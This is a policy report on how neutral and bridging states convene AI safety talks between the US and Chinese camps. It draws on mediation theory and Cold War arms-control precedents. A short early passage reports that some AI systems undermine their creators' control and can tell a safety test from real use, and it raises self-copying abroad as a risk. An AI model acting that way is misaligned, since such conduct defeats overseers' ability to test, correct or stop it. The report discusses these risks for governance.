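# Bridging states and neutral conveners between rival AI blocs

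## The hosts, the rivals and the kinds of meeting

The United States and China lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each gathers other countries around its own technology and rules. Some states and private organisations hold meetings on the dangers of AI with people from both camps. Officials attend some of these meetings, and scientists and company executives attend others. The venues have included an English country house and conference rooms in Geneva and Singapore.

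The United States and China matter so much because they hold most of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The United States has roughly 75% and China about 15%, according to the first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An understanding on AI risk between two other countries would leave out nearly all of that capacity.

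An *AI bloc* is a group of states organised around American or Chinese leadership in AI technology or rules. Each side now has its own organisation. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition launched in December 2025, works to secure the supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Its founding declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a China-led intergovernmental body that 29 states founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives its aim as promoting international cooperation and global governance on AI. By 10 November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement that established it, according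 to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

### Why one country's AI can endanger another

Cyberattack is the simplest case. Anyone with access to an AI model can use it from almost anywhere, and banks, hospitals and power companies around the world run many of the same programs. A weakness that a model finds in one of them exists in every country that runs that program. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026) summarises a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries. The assessment reported in February 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. Competitions are simpler than real, defended networks, so the ranking probably overstates what those agents could have done to a company at the time, but an attacker needs the same skill.

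If a model gives a small group expertise it lacked, and the group makes a contagious pathogen, the disease can spread to countries that had no say in how the developer guarded the model. The same assessment found that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse, though making a biological weapon also takes laboratory skill and materials.

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct it or switch it off. A system with internet access could, in principle, copy itself onto computers abroad, and the government of the country that built it could not then stop it alone. How likely this is remains the most disputed point of the three. A group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 stated that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators’ safety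 and control efforts". Fattahi also lists the finding that some models have learned to tell a safety test from real use. A government therefore has less reason to be reassured when a foreign company says its model passed its tests.

Scientists from both camps agreed on roughly this list in Beijing in March 2024, when they called for a ban on developing systems that can replicate themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell made the cross-border point again at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Even in a race, the leading country is exposed to accidents and thefts in the country behind, so it has a reason to care how well its rival's safeguards work.

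### Why Washington and Beijing struggle to discuss it

Other disputes between the two countries complicate that shared interest. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, though it licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. (VOA is the American government's broadcaster, and "SI", for super intelligence, is the current administration's name for AI.) Beijing describes these export controls as an attempt to keep technological hegemony by splitting supply chains, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). Beijing may therefore see an American proposal to slow or limit dangerous AI as having the same aim.

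Fear of espionage further limits what rival governments can discuss. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported it days before the American and Chinese presidents met. The same article quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that Washington and Beijing would look for ways to share methods of testing advanced AI. These aims conflict, because explaining how to test a model for hacking ability requires describing what hacking by a model looks like and, often, how advanced one's own models are.

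Domestic politics leaves negotiators little room. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A modest agreement with China would disappoint both of them. China's government is promoting its own organisation, WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join shortly before the Shenzhen summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The Post described WAICO as widely seen as a competitor to Pax Silica.

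In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. In mid-November the governments' emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was still not working, and they communicated mostly through senior officials who knew each other.

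### Who does what at a meeting

The *host* is the state where a meeting takes place. The *convener* is whoever invites the participants, sets the agenda and runs the meeting. In autumn 2023 the United Kingdom hosted two AI meetings that show the difference. Four scientists convened the first at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell. The research organisation FAR ran the event with a Berkeley centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The British government both hosted and convened the second, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, as its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) shows.

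A *mediator* is a third party that carries messages between rivals, proposes terms or applies pressure. A third party offering *good offices* does less. It provides a place to meet, communication and procedure, but makes no proposals. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American account, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024), named agencies on both sides and mentioned Switzerland only as the location. Judging by that statement, Switzerland provided good offices at most.

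*Neutrality* is a declared foreign policy of joining no military alliance and taking no side in wars. Switzerland is the usual example. *Non-alignment* is a policy of joining neither great-power camp while remaining free to take positions issue by issue, as India did in the Cold War. A state can follow either policy without hosting meetings between rivals.

A *bridging state* keeps working ties with both camps and uses them to bring the two together. Kazakhstan has such ties, having joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed WAICO's founding agreement in July, but it is a bridging state only if it also uses them to bring Americans and Chinese together. *Impartiality* is the participants' judgement that a particular host or convener treats both sides alike in its invitations, agenda and drafting. Participants can judge that a neutral state falls short of this, and they might conceivably consider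 a military ally of one side impartial.

### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats sort meetings by who attends. *Track 1* means talks between officials. The clearest AI example is the Geneva talks of May 2024, where officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments met officials from six Chinese government and party bodies. Because officials can commit their governments, they speak carefully and raise grievances, as the American delegation did in Geneva over China's misuse of AI.

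*Track 1.5* meetings bring officials and private experts together. The 2025 Singapore Conference on AI fits this description. It drew more than 100 researchers, policymakers and company leaders from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by staff of the Singaporean government agency IMDA. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for safety research.

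*Track 2* means talks between private experts only. The Ditchley meeting was a Track 2 meeting, and it opened a series called the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), whose website lists the signatories of each statement. The Safe AI Forum, the non-profit behind the series, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Participants commit only themselves, so they can say things their governments would not, but their conclusions then have to reach people with power.

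Meetings can fit more than one of these categories. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists spent the first day on a statement and the second presenting it to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. People with official posts also took part in the scientists' meeting in Venice that September. The signatories of its statement include an assistant chief executive of IMDA and the head of Singapore's AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced models).

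### The main meetings, 2023 to 2026

The table below lists the main AI meetings that brought the two camps together, as of late November 2026. *Issued* covers *joint texts*, which are documents that participants from rival countries agree to put their names to, and statements that one side or a chair released alone. The names are examples from longer lists. Those for Bletchley come from the encyclopedia entry *AI Safety Summit 2023*, which also lists the later summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part in the UN meeting in Geneva, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, which is probably closer to the actual attendance. The Shenzhen entry is based on Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) and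 VOA.

| Date | Host | Convener | Track | Who came from each side | Issued | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | United Kingdom (Ditchley Park) | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | 2 | US: Russell, Dawn Song, Max Tegmark. China: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi | Joint statement urging coordinated global action | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | UK government | 1, with company leaders | US: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. China: Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui | Bletchley Declaration | UK government; *AI Safety Summit 2023* |
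| 10–11 March 2024 | China (Beijing) | IDAIS | 2, then a day with officials | US: Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell. China: Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying | Joint statement on red lines | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
| 14 May 2024 | Switzerland (Geneva) | US and Chinese governments | 1 | US: White House, State, Commerce. China: Foreign Ministry and five other bodies | American statement | Watson |
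| 5–8 September 2024 | Italy (Venice) | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | 2, then a day with policymakers | US: Russell, Sam Bowman (Anthropic). China: Yao, Tang Jie (Zhipu AI) | Joint statement on AI safety as a global public good | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
| 2025 | Singapore | Singapore | 1.5 | Over 100 experts from 11 countries; IMDA's article gives no split by side | Singapore Consensus | *Strengthening global AI Safety* |
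| 22–25 July 2025 | China (Shanghai) | Safe AI Forum, two Shanghai institutes | 2, then meetings with officials | US: Russell, Gillian Hadfield. China: Yao, Zhou Bowen, Fu Ying | Joint statement on deception and human control | *International Dialogues on AI Safety* |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Switzerland (Geneva) | United Nations | 1, with private groups | US: a White House science adviser. China: a member state, its delegates unnamed in either account | Co-chairs' summary | Tanner and colleagues; CADE |
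| September 2026 | United States | US and Chinese governments | 1 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Agreement on an AI dialogue and incident channel | Berkowitz; Stan |
| 19 November 2026 | China (Shenzhen) | US and Chinese governments | 1 | Presidents Trump and Xi | No written text on military AI; separate accounts from each side | Rediff; VOA |

Four of these ten meetings took place in one of the rival states, so their hosts were not neutral. Three more took place in the United Kingdom and Singapore, which both signed Pax Silica's founding declaration in December 2025, after those meetings. Both also signed the American-led declaration of November 2026 on protecting AI technology, as did India, which hosted that year's summit in New Delhi.

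A host can issue visas and provide a building regardless of which agreements it has signed. But a Pax Silica member may find it harder to draw up a guest list that Beijing accepts, lead the drafting when scientists disagree over wording, or carry a private message that both Washington and Beijing believe. Which parts of the hosting role depend on being seen as impartial?

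## What a third party adds, and whether it must be neutral

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether third parties must be impartial, mostly with wars and border disputes in mind. In *The Intermediaries* (1967), Oran Young stated the traditional view that a third party's role depends on the rivals seeing it as impartial, with nothing to gain from helping either (quoted in Kydd, *Which Side Are You On?*, 2003). Even Switzerland could prefer the American or the Chinese terms in a particular negotiation.

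Saadia Touval and William Zartman observed that mediators are seldom indifferent to the terms of a settlement. They treated mediation as power politics, in which a mediator uses leverage to extract concessions. Kydd gives the example of Henry Kissinger after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. If Kissinger wanted Egypt to recover the Sinai, he did so because he hoped to gain an ally and weaken Soviet influence in the region.

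In 1992 Thomas Princen accommodated both views by distinguishing two kinds of mediator. A *neutral* mediator is weak and impartial, while a *principal* mediator is powerful and has a stake in the result. On this division, a small state passes on information and a great power pushes for terms. Kydd disputes this, arguing that even a third party that only passes on information may need to favour one side.

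### Facilitation, formulation and manipulation

Beardsley, Quinn and colleagues (2006) distinguished three styles of mediation. In *facilitation*, the mediator keeps the parties talking and sharing information. In *formulation*, the mediator proposes a solution or argues for one that is already available. In *manipulation*, the mediator adds rewards and threats to push the parties towards the outcome it favours. Using International Crisis Behavior project data on crises between 1918 and 2001, they compared the styles on whether the parties reached a formal agreement, whether mediation helped to end the crisis, and whether tension stayed lower afterwards.

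Druckman and Waters (2006), in *Research Digest*, report that mediated crises had better results than unmediated ones in reaching agreement, ending the crisis, and reducing tension lastingly. Part of that gap may come from selection, since rivals who accept a mediator are probably readier to settle than rivals who refuse one. Among the types of mediation, manipulation had the strongest effect on reaching agreement and ending the crisis, while facilitation did most for lasting reductions in tension. Formulation came second at producing agreements but did not reduce tension.

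No third country that has hosted an AI meeting can reward or punish both the United States and China on the scale that manipulation requires. These hosts are limited to facilitation and some formulation, such as drafting a list of research priorities for scientists to amend. When the aim is to lower suspicion and there is no immediate crisis, facilitation also has the better record.

*Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) reports less encouraging results from a laboratory experiment. As *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) describes it, 212 undergraduates at the University of Maryland played Ecuador and Peru in a scenario based on the two countries' 1981 border dispute. They negotiated by computer with no mediator, with one who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board, or with one who could also offer aid or impose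 sanctions. Pairs with either kind of mediator agreed more often than pairs with none. But only the mediator who could offer aid or impose sanctions left the players better off and shortened the crisis, and the one who only relayed messages may have lowered their average gains.

### Why a party may not believe a peacemaker

In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig tried to persuade Argentina's generals to withdraw. He sent an envoy to tell President Galtieri that Britain would fight and that the United States would support it. Galtieri replied that the British would not fight. Haig's warning was true, but Galtieri had good reason to discount it, because Haig sympathised with Britain and would have said the same even if it were false.

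Kydd contrasts this with Kosovo in 1999. Russia's envoy, Viktor Chernomyrdin, went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's latest terms. Kydd argues that Milosevic could believe bad news from Moscow because Russia was on Serbia's side. But Kydd also cites a scholar who argues that Russia's preferences had moved away from Milosevic's by then and that the threat of invasion mattered little.

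Kydd argues that even a mediator with no favourite can be hard to believe. If she cares only about avoiding war, she wants each side to concede, and the best way to get a concession is to warn that the other side will fight. She would give that warning whether or not it was true, so neither side learns anything from it.

The example below illustrates the argument and is simpler than Kydd's model. State A must either press a demand on state B or concede. B is tough with probability 0.4 and otherwise weak. Conceding gives A 50 and avoids war. If A presses a tough B, B fights, and the war is worth 20 to A. If A presses a weak B, B yields with probability 0.9, which gives A 80, and otherwise fights, which gives A 20. Pressing a weak B is therefore worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 on average.

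Without advice, A presses, because the average result of pressing is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 74 = 52.4, more than the 50 it would get otherwise. The risk of war is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46%.

Now suppose a mediator knows whether B is tough. If A trusts her, it will press when she says B is weak, with a 10% chance of war, and concede when she says B is tough, with no chance of war. A mediator who wants only peace will therefore say "tough" every time. A can work this out, so it ignores her and presses.

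A mediator who shares A's stakes, by contrast, tells A truthfully whether B is weak or tough, because she prefers 74 to 50 when B is weak and 50 to 20 when B is tough. A can rely on either message, so war happens only when a weak B unexpectedly fights, which is 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1).

| Mediator | Her advice | What A does | Risk of war | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Presses | 46% | 52.4 |
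| Wants only peace | Always "tough" | Ignores her and presses | 46% | 52.4 |
| Shares A's stakes | The truth | Concedes to a tough B, presses a weak one | 6% | 64.4 |

A mediator who wants only peace has a reason to lie because there is a 10% chance that a weak B will not yield. If a weak B always yielded, telling A the truth would never cause a war. In Kydd's model, the chance that the mediator's information is wrong has the same effect. The more accurate her information, the less biased towards A she needs to be.

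In Kydd's model, A also has more choice, because it can offer B a larger or smaller share of the thing in dispute. He measures the mediator's bias toward A by the weight she puts on A's share, where 0 means no preference and 1 means that she cares as much as A does. She gives honest advice only if this weight falls within a certain range. In his main illustration, the mediator's information is wrong 40% of the time, and war would take 0.3 from each of her and A, where the prize is worth 1. His formulas then give a range of about 0.78 to 1.38. Below that range, she will not admit that B is weak, because telling the truth leaves a 20% chance of war and lying only about 3%. Above it, the mediator, whom Kydd calls "more royalist than the king", cares so much about A's share that she urges A to stand firm when A would rather concede.

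Suppose Washington is deciding whether to insist on a clause that Beijing dislikes in a joint text on AI. A British official, whose government has joined Pax Silica, warns that Beijing will walk out. On Kydd's argument, Washington should take this warning more seriously than the same one from a Swiss official who would be happy with any signed text. But the British official may not know whether the warning is true. The closer a third party is to one side, the less it tends to know about the other, which Kydd gives as the reason good mediators are rare.

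He also mentions an exception, in which a mediator agrees with A on one issue and with B on another. A non-aligned state might favour Washington on protecting AI models from theft and Beijing on access to chips. Each government might then believe it even when it said something unwelcome.

### Impartial mediators whom the parties can believe

Kydd's unbiased mediator has no opinion about the terms of a settlement, but many people whom diplomats would call impartial think a fair deal lies somewhere in the middle. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus 2006) models a mediator of this kind, whose preferred outcome lies between the two settlements under consideration. In that model, impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones.

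The worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose the mediator thinks 70 is a fair result for A, and that war is as bad as a settlement 50 points away from that. When B is weak, telling the truth leads to a settlement 10 points off nine times in ten and to war one time in ten, which averages 14 points off. Lying makes A settle for 50, which is 20 points off. When B is tough, telling the truth leads to a result 20 points off, and lying causes a war. She therefore does better by telling the truth in both cases, even though she doesn't favour A over B. If she disliked war much more than this, she would go back to saying "tough" every time. Fey and Ramsay point out that Rauchhaus's result for impartial mediators holds only under some conditions on preferences and prior beliefs.

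Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, studied a problem closer to an agreement on AI safety, in which the mediator must build enough trust for the two sides to cooperate. A mediator who favours one side fails at this, and so does one who cares only about getting them to cooperate. In a single encounter, the mediator both sides can believe is one who cares about the issue, holds moderate views on it and does not stand to lose too much from conflict. In an earlier working paper, *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) put the condition more simply, saying that the mediator must prefer no cooperation to cooperation in which one side exploits the other.

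An agreement to test or limit advanced AI could fail in this way if one government kept its promise while the other secretly broke its own. A host that wants a signed declaration for its own prestige, whether or not the governments comply, is badly placed to vouch for either of them.

Repeated dealings make an impartial mediator more credible, because a lie that works once can lose her every later job. This favours a regular series of meetings over a single summit. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, argue that democracies are also more credible mediators, since their media are more likely to uncover a deception. Beardsley, Quinn and Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Mediating complex crises*, found that crisis mediation increasingly takes several attempts, so a third party may well need the good reputation it earned last time.

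### Where the mediator's information comes from

All of this assumes the mediator has information of her own. Kydd notes that a mediator can do research, talk to others or use intelligence services, and then takes her information as given. Fey and Ramsay ask what happens when she has only what the parties tell her.

In the worked example, a weak B wants A to think it is tough, because A would then concede. If A will believe the mediator, B has every reason to tell the mediator that it is tough. If A won't believe her, B can safely be honest with her, but what she learns is then of no use. Fey and Ramsay proved that this problem holds for any mediator, biased or not, and for any order of public and private messages, provided that each side can still reject a settlement and fight. Such a mediator can achieve nothing that the two sides could not achieve by talking directly.

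A mediator with her own sources can give both sides information they lack. In 1990, during a crisis between India and Pakistan, the American envoy Robert Gates showed both governments US intelligence and war-game results on how a war would go. Neither government had this information, and it gave both a reason to step back.

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani reached a more favourable result for mediators when each side is unsure of the other's strength. A mediator can be vague about part of what she has heard, so that each side stays uncertain enough to accept her recommendation. The two sides cannot arrange this between themselves. Kydd had objected that the mediator in earlier models of this type is an automaton. To keep the parties honest, she must sometimes allow a conflict she could have prevented, and a real mediator who wants peace would be tempted to break that rule.

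A host can check some facts about AI for itself, but only a government knows its own intentions. The host's AI safety institute can test a publicly released model for hacking ability and show both sides the results. To learn whether Beijing would really stop a training run, or whether Washington would trade chips for an agreement, the host has to rely on what officials choose to tell it.

On some subjects, the two sides have little reason to mislead each other. Kydd notes that people who are trying to find each other have no reason to lie about where they will be. Scientists who compare ways of detecting deception by a model are in roughly that position, as long as neither side gains when the other has bad tests. They need someone to bring them together but may not need a mediator.

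### What the statistics show

The strongest evidence that information matters comes from the political scientist Burcu Savun's 2008 estimates, reported by Fey and Ramsay. She rated mediators' information by their embassies in the disputing countries, their trade with them and their alliances. The predicted chance of success was 1.4% for mediators with no such information, 6.0% with low information, 18.2% with medium and 39.7% with high. But embassies, trade and alliances also give a state influence and a stake in the result, so the estimates cannot show that information alone raised the chance of success.

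Fey and Ramsay also reanalysed a database of 688 disputes between 1937 and 1984, which splits each dispute into phases. They separated go-betweens, who carried messages, from third parties who provided good offices or helped to set out the issues. The odds of a dispute ending were nearly three times as high when a third party provided good offices or similar help. The estimate for go-betweens was also positive, but so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or as large as that of good offices. The reanalysis therefore supports the claim that providing a place to talk helps better than it supports the claim that go-betweens add nothing, for which the evidence is weak.

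Rauchhaus used the same database and concluded that mediation aimed at sharing information was highly effective. Part of the disagreement is about labels. His "light mediation" includes good offices and conciliation. According to Fey and Ramsay, conciliation in this database meant that a third party caused negotiations to happen, which is close to convening. Fey and Ramsay's estimate for arbitration and conciliation together was positive and significant. The two papers disagree about the value of carrying messages, but both fit the idea that getting rivals to talk is useful.

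Studies of mediator bias conflict. Rauchhaus found that impartial mediators generally did better, with coders rating bias on a five-point scale based on aid, public statements and past relations. Kydd cites two studies that point the other way. Patrick Regan found that neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones, although he studied third-party interventions, a broader category than mediation. Christopher Gelpi found that in crises between 1918 and 1988, a challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits Kydd's view that mediators get concessions from their friends. Kydd concedes that many of these mediators were great powers, which may have used rewards and threats on their allies.

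One reason for the confusion is that bias can mean two things. According to *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Savun separated *absolute bias*, which is a mediator's closeness to one side regardless of its ties to the other, from *relative bias*, which takes both relationships into account. Kazakhstan would look biased towards Washington if judged only by its place in Pax Silica, and towards Beijing if judged only by its ties to WAICO, but its relative bias may be small.

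*Leanings and Dealings*, a study of civil wars that international organisations mediated between 1975 and 2004, found that organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members stayed disinterested. Supporting two armies is very different from signing technology agreements with two blocs, so the result applies only loosely to AI. Still, it suggests that a state with a stake in both blocs would be a better bridge than one that has stayed away from both.

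### Getting both sides to attend

A convener brings the rivals together before any of this happens. Fey and Ramsay argue that go-betweens add little, but they give two reasons why governments use them anyway. Sometimes the rivals cannot easily meet, as with the United States and North Korea, which have no embassies in each other's countries. Domestic politics can also make direct talks too risky. Before the Oslo accords, the Israeli government faced strong opposition at home to negotiating with the Palestinians, and Norway gave it cover for secret talks.

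Washington and Beijing have embassies and their presidents meet, so only the second reason applies to them. A convener has to persuade each government, company or scientist that the trip is worth making. A simple condition describes the choice. A party attends if

L + S > D + R

where L is what it expects to learn, S is what it expects to gain in standing, D is the domestic cost of being seen there, and R is the risk that something it says or brings will leak. The terms are hard to measure, but they show where a host or convener can make a difference.

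| Term | What a host or convener can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning (L) | Who is invited, what is on the agenda, whether people bring test results | How much each government lets its people disclose |
| Standing (S) | The rank of the officials who receive the guests, equal speaking time, a share in drafting | How the rival treats the party elsewhere |
| Domestic cost (D) | The presence of other countries, the level of the meeting, the amount of publicity | What politicians and voters at home think of the rival |
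| Leaks (R) | The security of the building, rules on phones, notes and quotation | The rivals' own spying, and what participants say later |

Improving one term can worsen another. A group photograph with a head of government raises a delegation's standing, but it may also hurt a delegate politically at home if their party wants a harder line on China. Keeping a meeting secret lowers the risk of leaks, but then attending it doesn't raise anyone's standing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety partly address this by publishing a statement with the names of its signatories, which gives the scientists public credit without disclosing who argued for what.

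The condition must also hold for both sides at once. If a convener adds a session on chip smuggling, American officials may learn more, but Chinese officials may not attend. Making Beijing a co-chair could have the opposite effect. A good convener therefore focuses mostly on the party closer to refusing, even if this makes the meeting slightly less attractive to the other.

Neutrality matters only through its effect on the four terms. Chinese participants might fear that an American ally will pass on recordings of their conversations, which raises R, or that critics at home will accuse them of submitting to an American process, which raises D. A neutral host lowers both fears, but it may offer too little in L and S to justify the trip. A host with ties to one camp can sometimes offer more, because important people from that camp will come.

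The AI meetings so far fit the view that a convener need not be neutral. China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley Park although Britain is an American ally, and American scientists went to Beijing and Shanghai. *Biased Mediation*, a formal paper on how parties choose mediators, similarly concludes that when parties know much less about each other than about themselves, they will accept a mediator whose bias is not too great, and that such a mediator can be as effective at promoting peace as an unbiased one.

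How much bias participants can tolerate in a host depends on what the host does. They can tolerate a good deal if it provides only rooms and visas, since they can see for themselves whether it has done so. They will tolerate less if it chooses the guests and drafts the text, because a slanted list or draft is harder to correct once the meeting has begun. If the host also passes on a private warning, Kydd's argument applies, and the government that receives the warning must believe that the host would have said so if the danger were small.

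## Neutral and non-aligned hosts in Cold War arms diplomacy

The Cold War is the fullest record of how much bias rivals will accept from a host. American and Soviet officials negotiated over nuclear weapons and European security in Geneva, Helsinki, Vienna and Belgrade, all in countries outside both NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the American-led and Soviet-led military alliances. Third countries hosted the talks, organised the procedure, proposed texts or did technical work, though few did all four.

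### Geneva, 1958: scientists design a way to police a test ban

In 1958 the nuclear powers were considering a halt to testing, but nobody had established whether one side could catch the other cheating. Scientists from both camps met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August to work this out. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a single team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent their own. Of these four, only the Soviet delegation contributed anything of substance, according to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an American account that the CIA declassified in 1993. No neutral country sent a delegation. Scoville mentions no Swiss role in the discussions, so Switzerland seems to have provided little more than the venue.

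The delegations spent the first two days arguing about the agenda. The Soviets wanted the West to promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded, while the West insisted on a purely technical meeting. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions from Moscow, and then gave way.

The scientists discussed each way of detecting an explosion in turn: sound waves, radioactive debris, seismic waves and radio signals. Soviet scientists tended to argue from theory that detection was easy, while Western scientists argued from test data that it was hard. For sound waves, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of nuclear tests and showed that the real detection ranges were much shorter than the Soviet figures. The Soviets accepted these conclusions with small changes.

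Some technical disagreements were really about spying. For several weeks the Soviets refused to include aircraft for collecting debris. They eventually agreed that each country's aircraft could collect it over its own territory with foreign observers on board.

Underground tests were the hardest to police because earthquakes also shake the ground. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. To tell them apart, the experts wanted at least five stations to get a clear record of the first movement. The size of the network therefore depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. For one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), the West calculated that the world needed about 650 stations, and the Soviets proposed 100. The West then suggested aiming for five kilotons, for which it wanted 160 to 170 stations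 and the Soviets wanted 130. Just before the conference ended, the Soviets accepted 160 to 170.

The experts recommended 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about 30 specialists, and about 10 ships. The Soviet Union would have had 15 to 20 of the posts. Even this network would leave 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more each year that could be either earthquakes or bombs. The experts agreed that inspectors would have to visit the sites of such events, which Scoville considered perhaps the most important Soviet concession.

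President Eisenhower announced that the United States was ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' report, and talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. But the experts had relied heavily on one underground explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, which showed that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had believed. In the *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, a State Department record from the Office of the Historian, the American physicist James Fisk called the new data considerably more reliable than Rainier's.

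More doubtful events meant more inspections on Soviet soil. According to a United Nations summary of the dispute, by the early 1960s the Soviet Union held that no international control system was needed, because modern instruments could detect almost any explosion from far away. The 1958 conference had disbanded long before, and each government drew its own conclusions from the new evidence.

Nobody built the network. In *The GSE Story*, the Italian seismologist Rodolfo Console (2025) compares it with later networks and concludes that it could have monitored events of magnitude 3 rather than 4. A magnitude 3 event shakes the ground about a tenth as much as a magnitude 4 event. The two governments may have fought over the weaknesses of a system that would have worked better than either expected.

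### The eight-nation memorandum of April 1962

The Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee began work in Geneva in March 1962. Its members were five NATO states, five Warsaw Pact states and eight others: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Diplomats called the eight "neutral" or "non-aligned", although Brazil and Mexico had a defence treaty with the United States.

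On 16 April the eight submitted a joint memorandum on a test ban. The United States and Britain wanted internationally staffed observation posts and a fixed number of inspections each year, and the Soviet Union had rejected both. The eight suggested relying on national observation posts, with an international commission of scientists to examine the data. They worded the passage on inspections loosely enough for each side to find its own position in it.

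In *Message From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Kennedy*, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan (1962), objected that under the proposal by the "eight well meaning neutrals", the accuser could not start an inspection. That right seemed to belong to the commission or the accused country, "not the plaintiff but the court or even the defendant". The United States resumed testing in the atmosphere nine days after the eight submitted their text.

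The Soviet Union said it accepted the memorandum as a basis for negotiation, but interpreted it as allowing inspectors in only if the suspected country invited them. In the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, a confidential cable of May 1962, the American delegation described its response to Washington. For four weeks it had addressed all its statements on the test ban to the memorandum, to appear to be exploring it seriously, without giving up any of the American position. It had also made the dispute appear to be about how to interpret the memorandum. The delegation noted that this had deterred the eight countries that wrote it from giving a definitive interpretation.

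Loose wording got both sides to discuss the same text, but it was also a weakness of the whole method, because the eight non-aligned states could not settle what the text meant without ruling for one side. A United Nations record of the debate shows that they told the committee they were offering new ideas, not a complete treaty. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty in Moscow without the eight. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, which allowed the three powers to leave the question of inspections unresolved.

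### How SALT came to alternate between Helsinki and Vienna

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), on long-range nuclear missiles and defences against them, began with months of bargaining over the venue. In June 1969 the US secretary of state, William Rogers, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States was flexible and mentioned Vienna and Helsinki. Gerard Smith, who would lead the American delegation, ranked Helsinki last. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes Smith later complaining that the Soviets "naturally pounced" on a city "almost at Leningrad's back door". Smith had security officials warn of the many Soviet agents in Finland, but Rogers felt that the United States had offered a choice and had to honour it.

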